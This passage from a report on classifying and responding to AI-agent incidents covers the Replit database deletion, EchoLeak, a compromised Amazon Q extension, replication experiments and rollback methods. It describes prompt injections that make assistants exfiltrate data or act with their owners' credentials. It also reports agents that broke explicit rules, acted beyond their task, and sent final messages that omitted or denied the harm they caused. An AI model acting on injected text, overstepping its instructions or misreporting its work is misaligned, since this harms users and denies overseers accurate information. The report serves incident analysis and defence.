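The argument for ASI02 is nearly as good. The agent's credentials for the production database gave it the technical ability to do what it did, and its task seemed to require a database change. Wang and colleagues describe a mundane hazard, in which the development work shared a database with the live site, and "rogue" is a strong word for an agent that made a mistake in that setup.

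Whether ASI02 applies depends on what "privileges" means in its rule. If it means technical permissions, ASI02 and ASI10 both apply, because the agent stayed within its permissions while breaking its instructions. If it also includes instructions, ASI02 does not apply. The first reading is more useful because permissions and instructions are different controls, which staff repair in different ways. ASI10 is listed first because the broken instruction is closer to the agent's decision than the credentials are. ASI03 does not apply because neither account suggests that the agent took credentials meant for someone else.

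Neither list has an entry for using the live database for development. The coder should describe that cause in words, because separate databases might have prevented the loss without any change to the agent.

#### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In the version of EchoLeak that Sotiropoulos describes, the user asks Copilot to summarise an email thread. A hidden message in the thread contains a request for the full conversation and earlier attachments, and the assistant starts to compile and send them. The incident meets the requirement for ASI01 because an attacker's text changed the assistant's goal.

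It is less clear whether Copilot acted as an agent. Kumar and colleagues rate it as an assistant, their lowest level of autonomy, because it was answering a user's request and had no continuing task of its own. But nobody chose to send the data out, so under their rule for automatic steps, sending it was the agent's action. ASI02 is a reasonable secondary code because Copilot used its ordinary access to do something unsafe.

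A deployer could reserve ASI03 for cases in which authority crosses from one user, agent or task to another, and ASI06 for material that continues to affect later tasks. Under a more literal reading, both codes could also apply to the Copilot leak. Copilot leaked the data with the victim's permissions, which resembles the abuse of inherited privileges in ASI03, and the email sat in a mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, which resembles ASI06. But nearly every prompt injection uses somebody's permissions, and many arrive in stored documents, so assigning both codes to all of them would add little information beyond ASI01. Because the narrower limits are stricter than the registry's, the deployer should apply them to every incident.

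#### A compromised extension for Amazon Q

In 2025, a compromised version of the editor extension for Amazon Q's coding assistant was available for five days. The security firm Koi reports that this version's start-up code launched the assistant with settings that skip every request for confirmation, and that over a million developers had the extension installed. Amazon said that the extension did not work during those five days.

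Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the case under ASI02, presumably because the attacker meant to use legitimate tools destructively. The evidence better supports ASI04, which requires only that the update was compromised. ASI02 requires that the agent actually used a tool unsafely, and Amazon says it never did. If Amazon is right, the event also counts as a near miss and the assistant as a target. Confidence is only medium because the classification depends heavily on Amazon's statement about its own product. A deployer whose logs showed that the attacker's code had run would add ASI02 and change the entry for who acted.

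OWASP's example for ASI04 is the GitHub MCP exploit, but it may not belong there. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, lets agents call tools that other parties publish. In Sotiropoulos's description, an attacker plants text that a GitHub tool returns to the agent, and the agent treats it as guidance and changes things on GitHub with its own credentials. If the tool was genuine and only the text was hostile, ASI01 fits better. A coder can ask whether replacing the tool with a clean copy would have stopped the attack. If so, ASI04 should come first.

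#### Air Canada's chatbot

The Air Canada customer relied on a chatbot's wrong answer when he bought his tickets. This is a clear case of misinformation, which is LLM07:2026 on the LLM list and was LLM09:2025 in the previous edition.

The only ASI code that could apply is ASI09. The registry's evidence rule fits if read literally, because a person relied on incorrect output and took the consequential action himself. Sotiropoulos's definition is narrower. It covers attackers who exploit people's trust to obtain unsafe approvals, and nobody attacked this chatbot. A more basic objection is that the case concerns an answer the chatbot gave, not anything it did with a tool. A deployer that defines agents by their use of tools would therefore place the case outside the list.

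"Out of scope" is therefore the better entry, provided the coder writes it in rather than leaving the field blank. Kumar and colleagues do this for 36 records, so readers can tell that the classification wasn't simply forgotten. A company that keeps chatbots and agents in one register might reasonably choose ASI09, but it would then have to use that code every time a customer acts on a wrong answer, and ASI09 entries could far outnumber the rest. If the chatbot had issued the tickets at the wrong fare by itself, it would have been an agent and the code would be ASI02.

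### How far coders agree

Because so many choices are borderline, a deployer needs to know how often two people would choose the same code. Kumar and colleagues decided not to report agreement between coders for the registry because its second reviewer, who checked all 487 records, could see the existing labels. The ASI codes for 175 of the 451 records in scope came from written rules alone, and nobody has independently coded those records by hand.

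The simplest measure, the percentage of incidents on which two coders agree, can flatter them. If each coder gives ASI02 to 90% of incidents at random, they will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders at a deployer independently choose primary codes for 50 events:

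| | Coder B: ASI01 | Coder B: ASI02 | Coder B: ASI10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: ASI01 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Coder A: ASI02 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 24 |
| Coder A: ASI10 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 12 | 25 | 13 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 39 of the 50 events, or 78%. Multiplying their shares for each code and adding the results gives the agreement expected by chance: 0.24 × 0.24 + 0.48 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.26, or about 0.37. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.37) ÷ (1 − 0.37), or about 0.65. This estimate is rough because there are only 50 events, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.83.

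The table is more useful than the single number because it shows which categories the coders disagreed on. Seven of the 11 disagreements are between ASI02 and ASI10. The same doubt arose in the Replit case, so one written ruling on what counts as a privilege could remove most of them. The problem would not have been visible in the totals, because one coder classified 14 incidents as rogue agents and the other classified 13, although they agreed on only nine.

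For comparison, Wang and colleagues had two AI models from different companies label incidents by setting, root cause and other features, and had a third model settle disagreements. Kappa between the two models ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. One author checked 30 of the results and agreed with all of them, while a recoding done without sight of the first labels gave kappas of 0.68 and 0.70. The researchers used their own categories, so the figures do not show how reliable OWASP codes are, although they suggest that agent incidents can be labelled fairly consistently. Two models may also make the same mistake for the same reason, so a high kappa does not show that the labels are correct.

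A deployer can measure its own agreement by double coding:

1. Give two people the same evidence file for each event and have them code it separately. Lock both sets of codes before they talk.
2. Include near misses if there are too few incidents, and add some public cases whose published codes the coders have not seen. Even 50 events give a wide interval.
3. Calculate kappa for the primary code. For secondary codes, treat each code as a separate yes-or-no question, because a coder may choose several.
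4. Have a third person settle each disagreement and add the reason to the written rules.
5. Once a year, mix some old events in with the new ones. If the same people now code them differently, their reading of the rules has drifted, and part of any trend may be due to that.

An AI model can serve as one of the two coders, which makes it affordable to double-code every event. It should come from a different supplier than the agent's model, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues don't let any model check its own work. A person should still code a sample blind, because two models may agree with each other but disagree with the staff who have to act on the result.

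## What catalogues and replications of incidents show

A deployer may have only a handful of incidents a year, too few to show which kinds of failure to expect. Public collections contain hundreds or thousands, and three groups analysed such collections in 2026. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from where each group got its cases. OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, although it would not have made the top ten on incident records alone. Wang and colleagues found prompt injection in 76 of 89 attacks demonstrated by researchers, but in only two of 72 incidents that did real harm.

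### The data behind OWASP's 2026 ranking

Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM list relied on a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson told the software security company ReversingLabs that automatic classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. The vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

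Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident records. The former stayed second, and the latter rose from sixth to third. Prompt injection came first in the vote but, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but its position near the top of the incident records lifted it from ninth place to seventh.

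Changing the weights can reverse the ranking. In an invented example, prompt injection scores 9.5 out of 10 in the vote and 1 on incidents, while misinformation scores 3 and 9. OWASP weights the vote at 0.75 and incidents at 0.25, which gives prompt injection about 7.4 and misinformation 4.5. With equal weights, misinformation would rank higher, at 6 compared with about 5.3. A deployer that trusts incident data more than expert opinion could therefore reasonably rank the two differently.

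A vulnerability database lists software flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so many of the 6,639 incident records may describe vulnerabilities that were demonstrated but caused no harm. The vote may also lean towards attacks, because mostly security specialists work on the list. Several of the project's sponsors sell security products, as the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced alongside the new edition, and Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam. None of this makes the ranking wrong, but customer-service managers might produce a different list.

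### Good defences or selective reporting

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect". In this account, security teams work so hard against injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because prompt injection would rank first either way. A high count would have shown that injection is common, and OWASP reads a low one as a sign that teams are fighting it well.

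There are at least two other explanations. Successful attacks may happen without becoming public, or few attackers may have tried. The three explanations predict different things about private records, such as the logs of companies and the case files of firms that investigate break-ins:

| Explanation | Attempted injections | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Many | Few |
| Successes stay private | Many | Many |
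| Few attackers try | Few | Few |

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 published injection exploits, including EchoLeak, and ran them against five recent models. Only two of 180 sessions ended in harm, although the injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with usable logs. They reran eight of the exploits with adjustments, such as an interface that loads images automatically. Five of the eight worked against an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, and between none and four worked against each of the five newer models. Newer models seem to resist known attacks better. But these attacks were already public and nobody adapted them to the new models, and Wilson thinks attackers are improving faster than models are getting better at detecting attacks. The experiment also tested resistance built into models, whereas OWASP gives much of the credit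 to security teams.

Selective reporting probably matters too. Of the 76 injections that researchers demonstrated, 44 disclosed data. A real victim of such an attack may never notice, and a company that does notice has little reason to publish what happened inside its custom-built agent. A deleted database is much harder to overlook, and its owner often writes about it. A classifier may also file a theft under sensitive information disclosure if the record describes the stolen data but not the email that started it.

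Comparing collections gives another reason to doubt that defences alone explain the incident counts. Wang and colleagues gathered reports from news stories, company statements, security advisories and researchers' disclosures. In their largest category, with 82 of 199 incidents, agents followed instructions from an untrusted source, which is the cause behind prompt injection. Prompt injection was outside the top ten in OWASP's records. The periods and categories differ somewhat, but both collections cover largely the same industry with the same defences, so most of the gap must come from which sources each group searched and how it classified the incidents.

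Public data are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. A deployer can learn more about its own agents by logging every injection that its filters detect and whether the agent followed it. The log will omit injections that the filters miss, so the deployer also needs to plant harmless ones, as it does to test human reviewers.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their catalogue, the Agent Incident Registry, by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needed a source they could open and a quotation that established the event. They excluded 52 leads that had no such source.

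Real harm occurred in 184 of the records, or 38%. Anyone looking for a risk estimate may be tempted to read this as the chance that an agent failure does damage, but the breakdown by type of disclosure shows why it isn't:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in live use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
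| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

In a responsible disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw, usually before anyone has exploited it, so harm is rare. Failures without an attacker usually become public because they did harm. The 38% is an average of these groups and depends on how many records each contributes. If researchers had disclosed another 200 flaws with the same 1% share of harm, the overall figure would have fallen to 27% without any agent becoming safer. If they had disclosed none, it would have been 89%.

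A single prolific publisher can also change the figure. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved real harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved real harm. Without that site, the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources, it is 40%.

Those 81 records are also the only ones among the 184 in which a generative AI agent took the harmful action. The others include 43 cases of physical autonomous systems without generative AI, as well as cases in which the AI was the target or a person acted on its output. A board interested in software agents should therefore start with the 81 records.

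The registry can neither confirm nor rule out a benefit from requiring approval for agents' actions. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those about agents that needed approval for consequential actions and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 23 of the 25 approval records came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. The other two approval records both involved harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares involving real harm were 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. This adjustment is imprecise because only two of the approval records describe live cases.

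The registry is even less useful for judging other controls. The news rarely covers controls that work, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources do not establish how any control performed.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products. They disclose this conflict of interest and describe it as relevant to their decisions about collecting and coding records. Doubtful cases left them some room for judgement. In 113 records, for example, it is debatable whether the agent acted. Depending on how those records are classified, between 27% and 42% of the records in which an agent acted involved real harm. The researchers give their sources and coding rules, so others can check particular decisions.

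### Incidents without an attacker

Wang and colleagues started from 253 reports published between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept the 199 in which they could verify the event and an action that the agent chose had caused the outcome. They left out incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious or the vendor's own infrastructure had failed. The two largest groups have almost opposite causes:

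| Evidence | Incidents | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm in live use | 72 | 62 | 2 |
| Attack that researchers demonstrated on a shipped product | 89 | 1 | 76 |

The other 38 incidents come from tests by AI developers and from reports on attack campaigns. Security researchers look for attacks, so it isn't surprising that they find them. Their demonstrations are good evidence of what an attacker could do but poor evidence of what most often goes wrong.

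Four causes account for 61 of the 72 incidents with real harm:

| Cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient, account or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or confirmed | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task to reach its goal | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 7 |

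In some incidents, agents missed an ordinary hazard while carrying out a task. One personal assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete. It lost that instruction when it condensed its record of a long conversation, and deleted more than 200 emails. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet got the unit of a payment wrong and sent a stranger tokens worth about $441,000. Coding agents posted internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts.

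In the blind recoding of these 72 incidents, the label for whether an attacker was involved differed from the original in only six. Even if all six were attacks, 56 of the 72 incidents (78%) would still have involved no attacker.

In the Agent Incident Registry, 34 of the 81 harmful records in which a generative AI system acted had no attacker, or 42%, compared with 86% in the collection by Wang and colleagues. The registry goes back to 2022 and also covers agents that criminals operate themselves, which Wang and colleagues exclude. Their narrower collection is the closer match for a deployer that wants to know how its own agents might fail, but the 86% is not a settled fact about agents. Both collections probably also miss thefts that nobody noticed, which would inflate the share of incidents without an attacker.

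Among all 199 incidents, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with one rose only from 50 to 59. The rise in incidents without an attacker could reflect more reckless agents, wider use of agents, more press interest or more openness from developers about failed tests. Without a count of agents in use, there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

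### Rebuilding an incident with a matched control

An incident report can give the wrong cause even when its facts are right. Wang and colleagues therefore use ROGUE-AI, a system of AI agents, to rebuild incidents offline and test whether the reported cause produces the harm. Each replication has one version with the reported hazard and a matched control that is the same except that the hazard is missing.

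In the Replit replication, the agent's task is to fix a search function in a demonstration app during a freeze on changes. The app's tests use the live site's database and rebuild a table each time they run, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so the same command does no damage. After each session, a program checks whether the records still exist, since the agent's account may be wrong.

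The effect of the hazard is the difference between two rates:

effect of the hazard = share of sessions with harm when it is present − share of sessions with harm when it is absent

This difference isolates the hazard only if the two versions are otherwise alike. Before the real runs, a scripted "reckless" agent must cause harm in the incident version and be unable to do so in the control. Other checks compare the two versions' files, tools and instructions, and a model from a different company reviews whether an agent doing the task normally would encounter the hazard.

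In the Replit replication, models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the report's explanation. The shared database made the deletion possible, but how often it happened varied widely between agents. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, never deleted the records in 60 sessions. Two finished products, Codex and Claude Code, didn't delete them in three sessions each, because they stopped to ask for permission.

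Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, the five models repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The table gives the rates with the hazard present:

| Model | All replications | No attacker | Untrusted instructions | Malicious components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 62% |
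| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues stress that all five models did more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, but the difference for DeepSeek's model was only one percentage point. Malicious components, such as a tool with hidden harmful code, caused far more harm than either condition. When all kinds of attack are combined, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one, by margins ranging from slight to clear. The experiment supports testing for ordinary hazards in addition to attacks, not instead of them.

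Harm rates varied more with the situation than with the choice of model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation, and differences between models explained 2%. After an incident, a deployer may therefore gain more from removing the hazard, for example by running tests on a separate database, than from switching to another supplier's model.

### What a replication cannot establish

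The 18% to 33% is not the rate at which agents fail in everyday work, because every one of those sessions contained a hazard. A deployer would also need to know how often its agents meet one:

incidents per task = share of tasks with a hazard × share of those tasks that end in harm

If one task in 1,000 contained a given hazard and 25% of those tasks ended in harm, there would be one incident in every 4,000 tasks. Replications provide an estimate of how often the hazard leads to harm. Public catalogues provide neither rate, so deployers have to use data from their own systems to estimate how often tasks contain the hazard.

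A replication also can't prove what happened in the original case. Reports often leave out the model's version, its instructions and the conversation before the harmful step, so Wang and colleagues have to fill the gaps with neutral defaults. A successful replication shows that the blamed cause can produce the harm in the models they tested. Twelve replications never produced the harm with any model, but this doesn't refute the original reports, because the missing details may have been decisive. Seven of the twelve were of destructive or cloud-computing incidents whose reports said little about what led up to the harmful command.

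ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, but it counted a replication as successful if any model caused the harm even once. The 89% includes results from older and weaker models, and replications that succeeded only after adjustments. The wallet mistake, for example, reappeared only with Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model. In the main runs, the five newer models reproduced the harm in 57 of 108, or 53%.

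Results also depend on how the replication is built. A second AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original replications. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the originals, but the two sets agreed on only six of the 11 incidents. The average over many replications is therefore more trustworthy than any single result. Simulation may also misstate the risk of a finished product. Codex and Claude Code each went through ten replications of destructive actions and did harm in only one, which involved documents whose contents were stored online and not on the computer.

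### Replications as a test before release

These limits matter less when a deployer compares two versions of the same agent. It can run both through identical replications and look for harm that only the new version causes. Running the full set on one model cost between $0.54 and $47, so a deployer could afford to repeat it for every release.

Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model than the five in the main experiment. On 63 replications, it did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the older models. It also avoided five mistakes that at least four of the older models had made. The other 45 replications gave no result, 30 because a safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a setup error. A deployer should report such gaps, since an agent that never attempts a task has not shown that it can do it safely.

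Three sessions per version, the number in the main experiment, can reveal a frequent failure but can't rule out a rarer one. In a replication about unauthorised edits to a wiki, GPT-5.6-luna did harm in one of three sessions at first and in 12 of 30 later. If none of n sessions ends in harm, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly:

upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

When no failures are seen, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 56% after three sessions, 11% after 30 and 1.3% after 300. The number of sessions tested should depend on how much damage the failure could do.

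The refund shop could build its own replication after its bad morning:

1. Set up a copy of the system with invented customers and no connection to real payments. One customer asks for a refund without an order number and shares a surname and postcode with another.
2. Make a control in which the second customer has a different postcode and everything else stays the same.
3. After each session, have a program check the copy's payment records for money sent to the wrong customer.
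4. Run the old and new versions of the agent at least 30 times in each condition, and keep the test for later releases.

Suppose the new version pays the wrong customer in 12 of 30 sessions when the postcodes match and in none of 30 when they differ. The shop has strong evidence that the matching rule is to blame and should not release that version. If wrong payments also occur when the postcodes differ, the agent has some other fault. Such a test covers only hazards that someone has thought of, and before that Tuesday the shop might not have thought of shared surnames. Public catalogues can't provide rates, but they are a useful source of hazards to test.

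### An incident form with only attack categories

Some deployers reuse a form from their security team on which staff select the type of attack, such as prompt injection, stolen credentials or malicious software. Of the 72 harmful incidents collected by Wang and colleagues, 62 would not fit any attack category. Staff would have to choose "other", force the incident into the nearest category or leave it out, and they would have the same problem with the refund shop's 46 wrong payments.

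If the quarterly figures include only attacks, the board will probably spend its money on stopping attacks. A prompt injection filter, for example, detects hostile instructions, but the refund agent's bad instructions all came from the shop itself and were not hostile.

Simple measures often helped in the replications. Wang and colleagues took cases that a model had repeatedly got wrong and added a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests delete the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did harm in one of 40 sessions, and the other models in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Repeating the user's rule helped much less than the specific warning, with a harm rate of 67% to 80%.

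Asking a user to confirm actions stopped all harm in the 27 sessions run with each model, but the user was a simulation that approved only what the task required. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about one dangerous command in seven, so a deployer should not expect tired staff to match the simulated user. Confirmation can also stop useful work, although its effect varied by model. GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it.

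A form that records the attacker in a separate field, as the refund agent's record does, can list causes such as "wrong target" and "unchecked authority". The refund incident would count as a wrong target because the money went to the wrong recipients. The form should also record what the hazard was and whether the agent had information about it before acting. If the agent never saw the hazard, a timely warning may be enough. If it saw the hazard and went ahead, as two of the five models often did, staff should remove the permission or add a check that the agent can't bypass.

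The agent's own summary is a poor source for these answers. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

The attack categories should stay on the form because malicious components did the most harm in the replications, and three months with no recorded prompt injections may only mean that nobody noticed one. Staff who have a year of reports could start by rereading those marked "other" and recording a cause for each, which would show how many failures the old form hid.

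## How to time detection, containment and rollback

An incident form should record when things happened as well as why. Six timestamps are enough to calculate how long staff took to detect an incident, contain it, roll back and repair its effects. The table lists these timestamps for the refund agent incident, assuming the manager on duty entered it in the register at 11:18.

| Timestamp | Refund agent | Log entry that proves it |
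|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | Tuesday 09:40 | The tool call in the action log, matched to the bank's record of the payment |
| Detection | 11:10 | The alert, or the first message in which someone describes the problem |
| Classification | 11:18 | The first register entry with a category and a severity level |
| Containment | 11:25 | The change of permissions, with no harmful action after it |
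| Rollback complete | 12:10 | The deployment record with the old version serving all requests |
| Effects repaired | Friday 11:10 | A list of all harmful actions, each marked as repaired or beyond repair |

Detection time runs from the first harmful action to its detection, which was 90 minutes for the refund agent. The other four intervals start at detection. Classification took 8 minutes, containment 15 minutes, rollback 60 minutes and recovery 72 hours. These intervals overlap, so adding them together would count the same time more than once. Detection time plus containment time gives the exposure, the 105 minutes in which the agent could do harm. Classification matters because some legal deadlines run from it, but staff who can see money leaving should remove the payment tool before they choose a category.

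Containment needs two pieces of evidence because switching off a tool may not stop payments already in a queue. If the last wrong payment had left the queue at 11:31, containment would have taken 21 minutes, regardless of when staff switched off the tool. An alert counts as detection even if nobody reads it, so the log should also record when someone opened it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether containment was slow because the alert went unread or because the tool took too long to switch off.

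The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists log fields that make such a timeline possible, including the time, the identity behind each action, the model version, the tool calls and an identifier that links entries across systems. The identifier is important when several agents share a task. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues warn in *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026) that examining entries one at a time can hide how an attack moved between agents. The clocks also have to agree. If the bank's records use universal time and the shop's log uses local summer time, the detection time will be wrong by an hour or more.

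### Where the clock starts

Software engineers have a similar measure. The DORA research programme, which is unrelated to the EU financial law of the same name, began measuring "mean time to recover" in 2014. This included recovery from failures with outside causes, such as a power cut at a data centre. In 2023, DORA renamed the measure "failed deployment recovery time" and limited it to failures caused by software changes (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*).

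The same limit makes sense for agents. Rolling back helps if a new version caused the harm, as at the refund shop. If hidden text in an email hijacked an agent that nobody had changed for months, the previous version probably has the same weakness. The form should then have "not applicable" under rollback and include the time until staff closed the weakness.

Measures with the same name can have different starting points. Apache DevLake's *DORA*, a page on software that calculates these measures, counts time from when the faulty version goes live. Counted that way, the refund agent's rollback took 190 minutes, compared with 150 from the first wrong payment and 60 from the alert. A published rollback time means little unless the organisation states which starting point it used.

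### Late discoveries and open incidents

Staff often find the first harmful action only days after closing the case. If a customer wrote in on Thursday about a wrong payment made at 09:15, the shop's detection time would rise from 90 to 115 minutes. The register should keep both figures and the date of the correction, so that nobody mistakes better investigation for slower detection.

Sometimes the logs don't go back far enough to show when an incident began. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a team that discovers a prompt injection attack has been working against its assistant for three weeks. A team with two weeks of logs could record only "at least 14 days." It can narrow the range by noting when someone last confirmed that the agent was working properly.

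An incident that is still open also needs a recovery time, recorded as a lower limit. If the shop had ended its reporting period at 17:00 on Wednesday, it would have reported "more than 29 hours". Leaving the field blank would drop the incident from any average, and the slowest incidents are the most likely to still be open.

### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the agent works and how often it goes wrong:

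harmful actions = actions per minute × share that are harmful × minutes of delay

An agent that takes 40 actions a minute, 2% of them harmful, takes 24 harmful actions in half an hour. The refund agent did harm more slowly, making about 0.44 wrong payments a minute. It made 39 of its 46 wrong payments before the alert and seven afterwards. Halving the detection time would have prevented about 20 wrong payments, compared with three or four from halving the containment time.

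Software can react much faster than the shop did. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) timed each stage separately in *AIR*, a system that checks an agent's work after each relevant step. On average, it took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and 11 to 26 seconds to respond, depending on the type of agent. The researchers had written the rules by hand for the hazards in their tests, so these times are for hazards that someone has foreseen. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

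### Four layers to restore

Rolling back an agent can mean restoring any of four layers, and sometimes several at once.

| Layer | How to restore it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and configuration | Redeploy the saved version | The old instructions may refer to tools or policies that have since changed |
| Model version | Switch back to the earlier model | The supplier may have withdrawn it |
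| Tools and permissions | Remove the tool or restore the old access list | Keys that the agent already holds may still work |
| Stored memory | Restore an earlier copy or delete the bad entries | Summaries based on the bad entries may survive |

The refund agent's fault was in its instructions, so redeploying the old ones was enough. If the agent had also saved "match customers by surname and postcode" to its memory, it might have kept paying the wrong people even after staff restored the old instructions. Rollback is complete only when staff have restored every layer that contributed to the harm.

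Memory is the hardest layer to restore because agents build new records from old ones. Deleting a record usually removes one copy and leaves the summaries drawn from it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 included any form of rollback.

After an attack, staff may not know which layer the attacker changed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cutting off the agents' credentials and outside connections first, recording the state of every layer as evidence, and then rebuilding each one from a protected source. Restored agents must not synchronise with ones that are still compromised. An attacker may also target the backups, so ordinary agents should have no access to them, and at least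 one copy should be offline or administered separately.

### Why a rollback does not recall a payment

Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo the effects of its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context and beliefs from the changes it has made to the outside world, because the two need different kinds of rollback. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and give draft ratings to 536 tools that agents can use. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the refund shop.

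| Class | Tools | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | Looking up an order |
| Restorable: the exact earlier state can return | 31 | Editing a private note after saving the old text |
| Compensable: a further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | 18 | Booking a courier whom staff can cancel for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover: repair needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | Paying a stranger who may not return the money |
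| Irreversible | 115 | Emailing one customer's purchases to another |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% make irreversible changes and only 15% make changes that can be fully restored. Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible doesn't contradict these figures, because they count each tool once, however often it is called. The ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75 and thought 67 of the actions were harder to reverse than the draft ratings indicated.

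The earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone has a full record of it, the person or agent undoing the action can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A wrong payment fails the second condition because the money is in someone else's account. An email fails the third as soon as the recipient reads it.

Backups meet the first condition but can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file after an agent's bad edit erased a later edit by someone else in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit in all eight, but removed the agent's edit in only the four where the two edits were in different paragraphs. It left the other four for a person to resolve. Similarly, if the refund shop restored its entire order database to 09:40, it would lose every genuine order since then.

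When staff can't restore the exact earlier state, they can take compensating actions. The idea comes from 1987 database research on long transactions. Each step in a transaction has a counter-step, and if a later step fails, the counter-steps for the completed steps run in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent systems that apply this idea to agents. SagaLLM prepares the counter-steps when it builds the workflow, and STRATUS has a separate agent that keeps a list of past actions and reverses them. For each wrong payment, the shop's counter-steps would be to ask the recipient for the money, pay the right customer and write to both. These steps limit the loss, but the shop can't make the recipient cooperate.

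*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint plus compensating actions for whatever the agent has already done. Under that definition, the shop's rollback took three days instead of an hour. Keeping rollback time and recovery time separate avoids this confusion.

### Damage from stopping midway

Stopping an agent abruptly can do harm. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares agents with chemical plants, where cutting the power can release heat and pressure that the running process was controlling. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez objects that it does not define one. The refund agent, for example, might be in an unsafe state if it halted after a payment had gone out but before the payment appeared in the shop's records.

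Restarting from such a state can duplicate a payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer at a simulated bank, then crashed the agent and restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tried again with a new reference number, so the bank treated the request as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ordinary software would have repeated the identical request, which the bank could have recognised as a duplicate. Staff should therefore compare unfinished requests with the bank's records before the refund shop restarts its agent.

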